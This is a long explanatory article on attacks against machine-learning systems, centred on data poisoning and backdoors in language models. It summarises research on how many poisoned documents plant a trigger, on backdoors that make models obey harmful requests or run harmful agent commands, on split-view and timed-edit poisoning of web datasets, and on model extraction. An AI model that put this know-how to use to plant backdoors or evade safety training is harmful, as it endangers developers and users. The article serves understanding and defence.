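# Cyber-attacks on AI systems: data poisoning, model manipulation, and the case for security education and forums

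## How a machine-learning system is built and where an attacker can reach it

Machine learning is a way of producing software in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most current artificial intelligence (AI), including the language models behind chatbots, is built this way. A cyber-attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave, stop it working, or steal something from it. Some of these attacks, such as using a stolen password to get into a company's servers, also work on other computer systems. Others are possible only because the system learned from data. An attacker can plant material in that data, change the finished model, or write text that misleads the model. Defenders have responded by testing data and models, using long-established measures such as access control, training staff, and setting up forums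 where organisations share information about attacks.

Researchers have worked on the problem for about two decades. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. The report is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, numbered AI 100-2. The other standard reference is *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attackers' methods from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of intrusions into ordinary computer networks.

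### One system, from raw text to daily use

Suppose an insurance company builds an assistant for its claims handlers on a language model downloaded from the internet. The insurer will write very little of the system itself. Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often carry out the data collection, training, deployment and application development.

A developer first gathers text, the training corpus. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the most efficient training. That is too much text to commission, so developers scrape public sources. In effect, everyone who publishes online is a supplier and can alter what they contribute. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and change what they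 serve. Private data has outside suppliers too. *Data*, an ATLAS entry reprinted in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, covers attackers who tamper with the labels that a hired labelling service produces.

Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, comes next. The model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus, and each wrong prediction slightly changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The developer runs this stage on its own or rented machines, so the people who could interfere are its employees, anyone who has broken in, and anyone who wrote the outside code it uses. Vassilev and colleagues list control of source code, including the random number generator and third-party libraries, among an attacker's possible capabilities.

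A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI had people write ideal answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of answers. A second model learned to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, pushed the language model towards answers that scored well. Post-training uses a small amount of high-quality data from annotators or large groups of participants, so an attacker who joins the group can tamper with the data without access to the developer's computers.

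The developer then packages the weights into files and uploads them to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face. A model that anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model. Anyone with an account can also upload a modified copy of somebody else's model, and an intruder who gets into the developer's account can replace the original. The insurer can't rely on its own later training to remove whatever a stranger has put in. Vassilev and colleagues report experiments in which hidden behaviour in pretrained models survived both a downstream user's fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) and additional safety training.

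At the insurer, engineers fine-tune the model on old claims correspondence, write standing instructions (the system prompt), and connect the assistant to the company's documents so that it can fetch relevant passages before answering (retrieval-augmented generation). If they also let it send emails or update records, it becomes an agent. At this stage claimants also become suppliers of the system's input. A letter attached to a claim enters the same stream of text as the insurer's instructions, because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, the decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

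During maintenance, users can become a source of training data. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment and maintenance. The last phase includes periodic retraining, because models degrade as the world changes. If the insurer retrains on logged conversations, whatever people typed last month shapes the assistant next month. The best-known example, included in CyberDefenders' guide for security analysts, *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. In 2016 Tay learned from live conversations, users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day.

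### Why there may be no faulty line to find

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, write a language model as a function f that turns input text into output text and depends on weights θ. With x for the input and D for the training data, two lines describe the whole arrangement:

output = f(x; θ)

θ = the weights that give the smallest total error on D

The second line is an idealisation, since training only approaches the smallest error, but it shows where the behaviour comes from. In a conventional program, an engineer who finds a security flaw can usually locate the faulty lines, correct them and ship a patch. The code that computes f is short and generic, and it runs a sound model and a sabotaged one in the same way. The difference lies in θ, spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would read a program. Interpretability methods,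 which try to work out what parts of a network represent, may help to spot planted behaviour, but Vassilev and colleagues still describe this use as a proposal.

So the repair may be to clean D and train again. The same trade-off appears in work on machine unlearning, which aims to remove one person's records from a trained model. Exact methods retrain from scratch or from a saved earlier state, which takes a lot of computation. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights with less computation but give weaker guarantees. The insurer cannot retrain from scratch because it has neither the original corpus nor the machines, so if the downloaded model proves bad, its realistic choice is to replace it.

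The insurer also cannot ask for a proof of safety. Some modern cryptography comes with mathematical proofs of security under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues know of none for the learning algorithms in wide use. They describe most mitigations as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work. They advise treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that a bad output does limited damage.

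Many weaknesses in the insurer's assistant will still be ordinary software ones. Grant Thornton UK and Manchester Metropolitan University, in their assessment for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, classed a vulnerability as AI if it arises only because machine learning is present, and as software if it would persist without machine learning. By this test, a planted passage in the training corpus is an AI vulnerability and an unpatched server is a software one. The distinction helps in deciding who should fix what, but one attack can involve both kinds, since an attacker may break into the unpatched server to poison the data on it.

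### What an attacker wants, knows and can touch

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can obtain information. An attacker might breach it by getting the insurer's assistant to repeat customer records word for word when it should only summarise them. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owner intended. An attacker could violate it by poisoning the training data so that the model wrongly summarises every document mentioning a particular name. Availability means that legitimate users can use the system when they need it. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs chosen to consume far more computation than normal ones, so other users have to wait.

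NIST's vocabulary differs from this in two ways. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" for attacks that security engineers would classify under confidentiality, including theft of the model itself. For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add a further goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's output. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt that circumvents a model's safety training.

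A threat model describes what an attacker wants, what they know and which parts of the system they can reach. White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the system, while black-box attacks assume little beyond the ability to send queries. Real attackers often have partial knowledge, which the literature calls a gray-box setting. Testers use white-box assumptions, even though they look unrealistic, to find out how a system performs in the worst case.

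Because the insurer chose an open-weight model, an outsider who learns which one it uses can download the same model and practice attacks on it in private, though without the insurer's fine-tuned weights or its documents. Finding out may take little effort, since MITRE describes attackers reading a company's research papers and technical blogs to learn what it runs. A closed model would remove some of this advantage but not all of it, since Vassilev and colleagues report that some attack text developed on open-weight models also works on closed ones.

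The NIST taxonomy distinguishes between control of training data, control of the model, control of resources that the model will read, and query access. Some of these are much harder to get than others. Anyone can post a web page, but few people can edit a developer's weights, so a laboratory result should always be reported with the access the attacker was assumed to have.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a word, a visual pattern or a circumstance. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes ordinary tests. Vassilev and colleagues identify backdoor poisoning as the only attack in the literature on predictive systems (those that classify or forecast) that requires control of data both at training time and in use, because the attacker has to plant the behaviour and then present the trigger. With a language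 model, the attacker may not need to present the trigger if it is something that ordinary users will type anyway.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model does what the attacker wanted. If testers put the trigger into 200 prompts and the model does what the attacker wanted in 150, the rate is 75%. Testers also need to check how the model behaves on prompts without the trigger, because a backdoor that is always active will soon be discovered.

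### Families of attack

The two-line description of a model also sorts the attacks, since an attacker can change D, θ or x.

| Family | What the attacker changes | Access needed, in NIST's terms | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | D, the examples | Training data control | Text planted online before the developer gathers its corpus |
| Altered models | θ, the weights, or the files around them | Model control or source code control | A doctored copy of the model on a hub |
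| Manipulated input | x, what the model reads in use | Query access or resource control | Instructions hidden in a claimant's letter |

Data poisoning and model poisoning overlap. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* covers changes to data or its labels that plant a weakness for a trigger to activate later. Its *Poison AI Model* entry covers direct edits to the weights and further fine-tuning, but also training on poisoned data, so some attacks fall under both entries. The practical difference is who does the training. In data poisoning, the victim unknowingly trains the damage into its own model, and the attacker has to get past the victim's data filters. An attacker who publishes a ready-made model completely controls its training and only needs to persuade somebody to download it.

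Attacks that manipulate a system's input have been documented longest outside language models. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made vision systems read stop signs as speed limit signs. For language models, they distinguish direct prompting, where the attacker is the user, from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in material that the system will read for someone else.

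NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by type of system, stage, goal, access and knowledge, which suits a designer asking what could go wrong. MITRE instead groups an intruder's actions into 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, and two are specific to AI: gaining access to a model, and preparing the attack on it, for instance by training a substitute model. Under persistence, MITRE describes intruders who leave behind poisoned data or a manipulated model to keep access after the victim changes its passwords. Poisoning can therefore come late in an ordinary break-in as well as at the start.

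ATLAS changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, expanding coverage of agents and language models. They also report that MITRE now issues monthly releases. CyberDefenders counted about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. The case studies include companies' tests of their own systems, so their total is not a count of crimes. Cunningham and Dotter also describe a filter by maturity. MITRE's maturity labels, which run from "Feasible" through "Demonstrated" to "Realized", help readers tell a laboratory possibility from an established threat.

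### Theft

An attacker can also take something from a system without altering it. One way is to copy a model by querying it, which researchers call model extraction. In 2020 Microsoft's red team, staff who attack the company's own systems to test them, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources automatically. According to CyberDefenders, the team built a working copy of the model by querying it, without touching its code. They then found inputs that the copy mishandled and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

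It is less clear how far this extends to large language models. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that extracting an exact copy is impossible, and that extracting even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in general. Attackers rarely need either, as the Microsoft exercise shows. More recently, Carlini and colleagues used queries alone to recover the internal width and one layer of commercial language models. The owners meant to keep such details secret, but they are far less than the whole model.

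Stealing the weights themselves is closer to conventional data theft. MITRE lists software repositories, container registries (stores of packaged software), model repositories and cloud storage as common places to look. The insurer's base model is free to download, so a thief would want the fine-tuned version, which was trained on confidential claims files.

The model's answers may also expose the contents of those files. Language models memorise some of their training text, and an attacker who supplies the beginning of a passage can sometimes get the rest, including email addresses and phone numbers. Researchers have recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles from a single sentence. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction works better the more the attacker already knows, and that larger models are more likely to reproduce text exactly. The output is not always reliable, since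 a model may attach a real address to the wrong person.

Each kind of theft needs its own defence. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result of training, protects the training data but gives no guarantee against copying the model. Limiting queries and checking for suspicious ones makes copying harder, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round them. None of these defences stops someone from copying the weight files off a server.

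## How poisoned training data changes what a model learns

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Outsiders can attempt it because the developer does the training, but they cannot see the training run and have to guess how a few planted examples among many clean ones will affect the model. Much of the research is about how many planted examples an attack needs and whether training on more clean data protects the developer.

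### The attacker's problem and the developer's

In the earlier description of a model, one dataset D determined the weights θ. Poisoning adds a second dataset, P, which the attacker writes. Two lines then define the attack:

attacker: choose P, within a budget, to make A(θ_P) as large as possible

developer: θ_P = the weights that give the smallest total error on D and P together

A is a score for how well the attack works. Researchers call this a two-level problem because the developer's training is nested inside the attacker's choice of P. Each candidate for P leads to different weights, and the attacker can judge it only by those weights. The budget can be a number of examples or a share of the whole dataset, and which one a study uses matters a good deal.

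The developer's line describes ordinary training. It treats the clean data D and the poison P the same way, so learning the poison well improves the model's score on the developer's own measure.

The objective function A depends on what the attacker wants. For someone trying to ruin a spam filter, it could be the filter's error rate. For a backdoor, it has to reward both a high attack success rate and normal behaviour without the trigger.

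With a small model, an attacker can come close to predicting how poisoned data will change what it learns. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends on only some of its training examples, so an attacker can calculate how adding an example will move the boundary. Biggio and colleagues did this in a 2012 paper, which *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) cites as early work on the subject.

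Nobody can do the same for a large language model, because testing each candidate for P would mean pretraining another model. In the experiments described here, the researchers wrote the poison by rule of thumb, usually placing the trigger next to the wanted behaviour in many examples. When such an attack fails, a better-designed poison of the same size might have worked.

### Label flipping, backdoors and clean-label poison

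The simplest way to poison training data is to mislabel it. If the insurer in the earlier example pays a contractor to mark old claims as genuine or fraudulent, a dishonest contractor can mark some of the fraudulent ones as genuine. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, describe this attack, called label flipping, as lowering a model's overall performance. The insurer has a fair chance of noticing, because the model will do badly on a test set with correct labels.

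A backdoor attack leaves the model's test score unchanged. The standard early reference is BadNets, a 2017 paper on image classifiers, which used pixel patterns as triggers. Later researchers used rare words, then sentence structure and writing style. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used emotional tone. They had a language model rewrite instructions in a different tone, such as a hostile one, without changing the task, and paired the rewritten versions with a fixed response. They poisoned 1% of the training examples (364 instructions in their main dataset) and report attack success rates above 98.25% on four language models of about 7 billion parameters. No single word triggers the behaviour, so a search for suspicious words would find little.

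In clean-label poisoning, every example carries a correct label, so a person who checks the labels will find no mistakes. An attacker might add a small pattern to photographs of dogs, all labelled "dog", hoping that the model will treat the pattern as a sign of a dog. The attack is harder to carry out because the model can learn to recognise dogs from their ordinary features and ignore the pattern. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes one way round this, published by Turner and colleagues in 2019, in which the attacker weakens the natural features of the image so that the pattern becomes more useful to the model.

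### A worked example: the spam filter

A naive Bayes spam filter counts, for every word, how many spam messages and how many legitimate messages contain it. In the simple version used here, the filter takes each word in a new message, divides the word's frequency in legitimate mail by its frequency in spam, and multiplies the results together. A product above 1 favours "legitimate" and a product below 1 favours "spam". (The filter also allows for how common spam is overall, which makes almost no difference when the two classes are about the same size.)

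A word that never appeared in spam would make the filter divide by zero. Add-one smoothing prevents this by adding two imaginary messages to each class, one with the word and one without.

Suppose the filter learns from 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. The attacker picks a word that appears in none of them and gets 20 messages containing it into the training data with the label "legitimate". The filter now calculates:

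frequency in legitimate mail = (20 + 1) / (1,020 + 2) = 0.0205

frequency in spam = (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) = 0.0010

The word favours "legitimate" by about 21 to 1, so adding it to a spam message gets the message through even if the rest of the text favours spam by 15 to 1. An attacker who needs a stronger effect can put a second unused word in the same 20 messages. Naive Bayes treats words as independent, so the two together favour "legitimate" by more than 400 to 1.

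If the filter gets ten times as much clean mail and the poison stays at 20 messages, the legitimate frequency falls to 21 in 10,022 and the spam frequency to 1 in 10,002. Both shrink by about the same factor, so the ratio stays at about 21 to 1, even though the poison's share of the data falls from 1% to 0.1%.

The outcome is different if the attacker picks a word that spammers already use. Suppose the word appears in 1% of spam and, before the attack, in no legitimate mail. In the smaller dataset, 10 spam messages contain it, and its spam frequency is 11 in 1,002. In the larger dataset, 100 spam messages contain it.

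| Clean messages | Word absent from clean mail | Word in 1% of spam |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate | about 21 to 1 for "legitimate" | about 1.9 to 1 for "legitimate" |
| 10,000 spam and 10,000 legitimate | about 21 to 1 for "legitimate" | about 0.2 to 1, or 5 to 1 for "spam" |

With the larger dataset, the attacker would need about 190 poisoned messages instead of 20 to get back to 1.9 to 1. The number of poisoned messages needed is therefore roughly proportional to the size of the dataset when the trigger is a common word, and fixed when the trigger never appears in clean data. More clean data helps the developer only if some of it contradicts the poison. Since the attacker chooses the trigger, there is no reason to expect a common word.

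A language model differs from this filter in ways that limit the comparison. It has no separate entry for each word, so learning about one thing can interfere with what it has learned about another. Later training can also weaken what it learned earlier, whereas the filter's counts never fade.

### The constant-number result

Until recently, most experiments on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues, in 2024, used 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could place. The assumption also implied that larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text.

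In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that implication directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that a widely used estimate gives as most efficient. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran every configuration three times with different random seeds because results vary from run to run.

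Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To test the attack, the researchers had the model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so gibberish scores high. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

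The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at all four model sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was no harder to poison than the smallest, although it had seen more than 20 times as much clean text.

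The larger models in that comparison also trained on more data, so either extra clean text does nothing to weaken the backdoor, or it does and larger models make up for it by learning more from each example. To test this, the researchers also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of text. Anthropic reports in its own account of the study that the gibberish began after roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of how much text the model had trained on. That supports the first explanation, though only over a fourfold range of data and for fairly small models.

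Souly and colleagues then tested a more specific behaviour on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints saved during pretraining. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point, using poisoned text designed to make the model switch from English to German when it encountered the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack was about equally successful at every share once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

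The number of poisoned examples needed depended somewhat on how they were spread through training. A model learns in batches, adjusting its weights once per batch, and when the researchers put many poisoned examples in each batch, it took more of them in total for the poisoning to work. They guess that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each batch contains. They add that an outsider's poisoned examples would rarely be so concentrated.

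### Gibberish, and how long it lasts

Most of the models in this study learned to produce gibberish, which is close to harmless. Somebody could use such a backdoor to stop a chatbot from processing a particular document, but the user would see at once that something had gone wrong. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They could test whether a model had learned to obey dangerous requests only after post-training had taught it to refuse them.

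Anthropic notes that earlier work had found it harder to plant vulnerable code or get around safety training than to cause gibberish, and that nobody knows whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for such behaviour or for larger models. Anthropic also points out that attackers' main difficulty was getting any particular text into the corpus, rather than producing enough documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines that difficulty by following text that outsiders add to other people's websites.

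The backdoors also faded when the researchers continued pretraining on clean text. They started with Pythia models that switched to German on almost every triggered prompt and trained them for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Because they compared only three ways of mixing it in, they draw no conclusion about what determines the pace.

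In a second test, the researchers trained the poisoned Pythia models to counter the planted behaviour, using examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. The attack's success rate dropped almost to zero. For a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo that they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 50 to 100 such examples removed most of the effect. These results probably overstate how well the defence works, since the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted would have to hope that ordinary post-training happened to correct it. The researchers say they have not shown that their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

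### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach than web text, because the attacker has to be one of the people who supply it. Souly and colleagues consider such an attack possible but say that few people have studied how practical it is.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The training data mixed harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that contained the trigger and came with harmful answers. Whether the attack worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the total grew from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or when the prompt contained something that only resembled it.

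The same held for GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave success rates above 80%, whether there were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples. A formula the researchers fitted to these runs implies that a hundredfold increase in clean data requires only about five more poisoned examples. They caution that other formulas would fit nearly as well.

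Other groups have since found similar thresholds. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that attack success rose quickly beyond about 50 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. They also found that the number of poisoned examples decided the outcome, although their agent backdoor needed far more of them.

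| Study | Stage | Behaviour tied to the trigger | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 250 worked, 100 did not |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Answering in German | 50 to 90, for success above 80% |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fine-tuning | Complying with harmful requests | About 50 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | An extra, hidden action by an agent | None worked below 750 |

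"Constant" therefore means that the number hardly changes with the amount of clean data. It still varies a good deal between behaviours and training settings. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights, from 16 times a base value to the base value itself, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. The effect of poison placed at the start of fine-tuning had mostly worn off by the end, and the attack worked best when they spread the poison evenly.

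Fine-tuning can also damage a model without any attacker. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish backdoors from safety alignment drift, in which a model's refusals become less reliable on all sorts of prompts, without any trigger. In their tests, even benign examples could weaken a chat model's safety training. If the insurer's fine-tuned assistant starts to answer requests it used to refuse, that alone does not show that somebody tampered with the claims letters.

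### Studies that measure poison as a share

The same poisoning can be described as a share of the training data or as a number of poisoned examples. Liu and colleagues report a rate of 1%, but their 364 poisoned instructions would also be enough under several of the thresholds in the table. Their main comparison held the rate fixed, so it cannot show whether the rate or the number was responsible. To separate the two, researchers have to change the amount of clean data while keeping the poison the same, and many studies that report percentages have not done that.

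For some kinds of poison, the share of training data that is poisoned probably does matter. A 2025 study of medical language models in *Nature Medicine* planted medical misinformation and measured it as a share of training tokens. False claims about real treatments resemble the spam word that was already in use, because a large corpus also contains accurate statements about the same treatments. By the same arithmetic as in the spam filter, more clean text should weaken such poison. The experiments by Souly and colleagues cannot settle the question, because their clean text contained no information about what should follow their triggers.

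Halder and colleagues studied a case without any trigger. They replaced a share ε of the pretraining text with poison and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. In their theory, training minimises

(1 − ε) × error on clean text + ε × error on poison

so the share appears directly in what the developer minimises. A simple argument then predicts the damage. A small amount of poison moves the weights a distance proportional to ε away from the best clean solution. Close to that solution the error rises with the square of the distance, much as the ground rises near the bottom of a bowl. Halving the share should therefore cut the damage to a quarter.

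Their measurements did not fit this simple argument. Damage grew as a power of ε, but the power was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. They suggest that the argument fails because much of what a model learns from text comes from rare examples, and they show that a simplified model with this property produces fractional powers. They present the extension to real language models as a hypothesis. Whether or not it is right, their result does not contradict the constant-number finding, because they measured general quality at higher poison levels than those in backdoor studies.

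In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then put each model through clean post-training to make it an agent. The poison was designed to make the agent issue a harmful command when a prompt contained a trigger. In the strongest version of the attack, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts.

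They then reduced the amount of poison for a different, weaker trigger. The success rate in that run was 20% at 0.1% poison and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. That works out to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to cause gibberish in every model Souly and colleagues trained.

Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so they did not test whether more clean data weakens a given number of poisoned documents, and this is not a failed replication. Their lower rates come from single training runs, and the result at 0.0005% was higher than the 0.8% they found with twenty times as much poison, a difference they attribute to noise. But they measured success at a harmful act, after full post-training. Their result suggests that a few hundred documents may not achieve much for an attacker whose goal is more ambitious than gibberish, although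 1.4% is above the zero they recorded on the same tasks without the trigger.

Evidence also comes from preference training, the part of post-training in which people compare pairs of answers. In work cited by Clarke and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr could not produce a backdoor that worked across all harmful requests when they poisoned less than about 5% of the comparisons.

The effect of model size is less clear. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate rose with size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, but all three models trained on the same text and the largest was small by current standards. Li, Liu and their co-authors compared several fine-tuning attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. One attack, which transfers a backdoor from one language to another, had worked almost perfectly on larger models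 in earlier research but failed completely on their models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

### When clean data makes the poison work

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor possible, although the spam filter example suggests that extra clean data either weakens a backdoor or has no effect on it. They named the effect after homeopathy, which they note is a pseudoscience, because its practitioners claim that dilution strengthens a remedy.

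In the main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The answers contained only numbers, so the method closely resembles clean-label poisoning. Earlier work had shown that a model fine-tuned on such lists can pick up traits of the model that wrote them. After fine-tuning on 5,000 of these lists, the new model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned the name, and never otherwise.

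The extra training steps that came with the larger dataset did not by themselves explain the result. A model trained only on the poison for the same number of steps did not answer in German, and one with twenty times as much poison did so at most 4% of the time. When the dataset was held at 30,000 examples and the share of poisoned examples varied, success peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and was zero at both extremes.

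Researchers put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 in a small image classifier's training data and labelled them all "7". They tested the classifier on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, and it classified 9.8% of these as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, it classified 60.5% of the test images as 7.

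The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples cannot tell whether German goes with the trigger or the task, because the two always appear together. It attributes the trait mostly to the task, because the task is a much larger part of the input and linking the trait to it takes a smaller change in the weights. The trait then fails to appear in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent. If training also includes clean examples of the same task, the model can learn that the task does not go with German, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation.

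They express this in a formula for L, the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03 however many the developer adds. The experiment with number lists was consistent with this, since the model produced no German at all when general instruction data replaced the clean lists.

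The formula also suggests a possible explanation for the constant-number result. As n_c becomes very large, the last term disappears and L approaches 1 / (1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. A pretraining corpus is overwhelmingly clean, so it might already be close to that limit, and adding more clean text would then change L very little. Clarke and colleagues have not tested pretraining, however. Their language-model experiments used two small open-weight models and almost always a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The effect also depended on the training algorithm. When they replaced their usual optimiser with a simpler one, the models never answered in German. They present the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and it does not account for why some models learned the trait from poison alone once there were 50,000 poisoned examples.

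## How planted text travels from a web page to a deployed model

The experiments described so far began with poison already in the training data, but an outsider first has to get it there. The planted text must be on a page when a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) visits. It must survive the software that reduces the page to plain text, and then pass the developer's filters. What the model learns from it must last through post-training and still have an effect when somebody uses the model. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much of the planted text and its effect is lost at these stages.

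### Lapsed domains and timed edits

Most early research assumed that the attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an outsider could do this, both of which depended on how maintainers distributed large datasets.

Maintainers of image datasets usually publish a list of web addresses with captions, because copyright, privacy and storage costs keep them from distributing the images themselves. Users download the images from those addresses, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and a new owner can put any image at the old address, while the dataset keeps the original caption. This attack is called split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

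At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on lapsed domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. Older datasets were more exposed. Lapsed domains accounted for 6.48% of the images in a 2010 dataset of faces, against 0.71% in LAION-400M, which dates from 2021. Even a new dataset could be exposed, because domains can lapse while it is being compiled. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images.

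To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten lists and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They answered every request with an error message, so they poisoned nothing.

The researchers tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches images to text. The model put a chosen image into the attacker's preferred category 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag a particular image as obscene, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

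Planted text could also have entered training data through Wikipedia, which forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of its articles. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the program that made the snapshots worked through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could have estimated when it would reach an article and edited the text shortly beforehand. The snapshot would have kept the edit even if a volunteer undid it soon afterwards.

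The researchers made no edits. Using Wikipedia's own records, they estimated that an attacker could have inserted malicious text into 6.5% of English articles if there were no other obstacles, but they expected rate limits and bans to keep the real figure far lower. In the other languages they studied, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when each article will be copied.

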